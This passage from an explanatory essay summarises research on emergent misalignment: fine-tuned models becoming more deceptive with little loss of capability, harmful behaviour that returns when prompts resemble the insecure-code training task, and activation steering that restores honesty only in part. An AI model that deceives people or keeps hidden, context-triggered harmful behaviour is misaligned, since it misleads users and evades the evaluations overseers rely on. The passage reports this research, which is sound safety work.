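Six of the eight models stayed within two points of their original capability scores. Gemma-4-31B is the clearest case, because it became much more deceptive while its capability and coherence hardly changed. Ministral-3-14B changed most but also lost the most capability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the capability tests but gave far fewer coherent answers, which suggests those tests miss some of the damage. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, perhaps because the training method reached less of its unusual architecture.

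These results fit the orthogonality thesis, since two versions of a model can be about equally capable and behave very differently. But they don't show that final goals can vary as freely as behaviour. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so the fine-tuned models had acquired bad habits rather than a single-minded aim like the sand-counter's.

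The behaviours are also less closely linked than the first experiment suggested. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave harmful answers to Betley's original questions at the same rate. In 68% of these pairs, the shifts in at least one kind of behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Models that score the same on a general test of harmfulness may therefore differ a lot in how much they deceive.

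Further training can reverse much of the change. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a GPT-4o model on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. With 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no harmful answers on the usual test. But when the prompt resembled the original programming task, the model again gave harmful answers to two of the eight questions. The second round of training made it behave well in most settings but did not fully remove what it had learned from the insecure code.

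Developers can also restore part of a bundle without the rest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model that gave harmful answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial data. Its score on an honesty test had fallen from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then shifted its internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty in the original model. Two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6% but reduced harmful answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%. In Habermas's terms, the model had become more sincere than the original, but much of what it recommended was still wrong.
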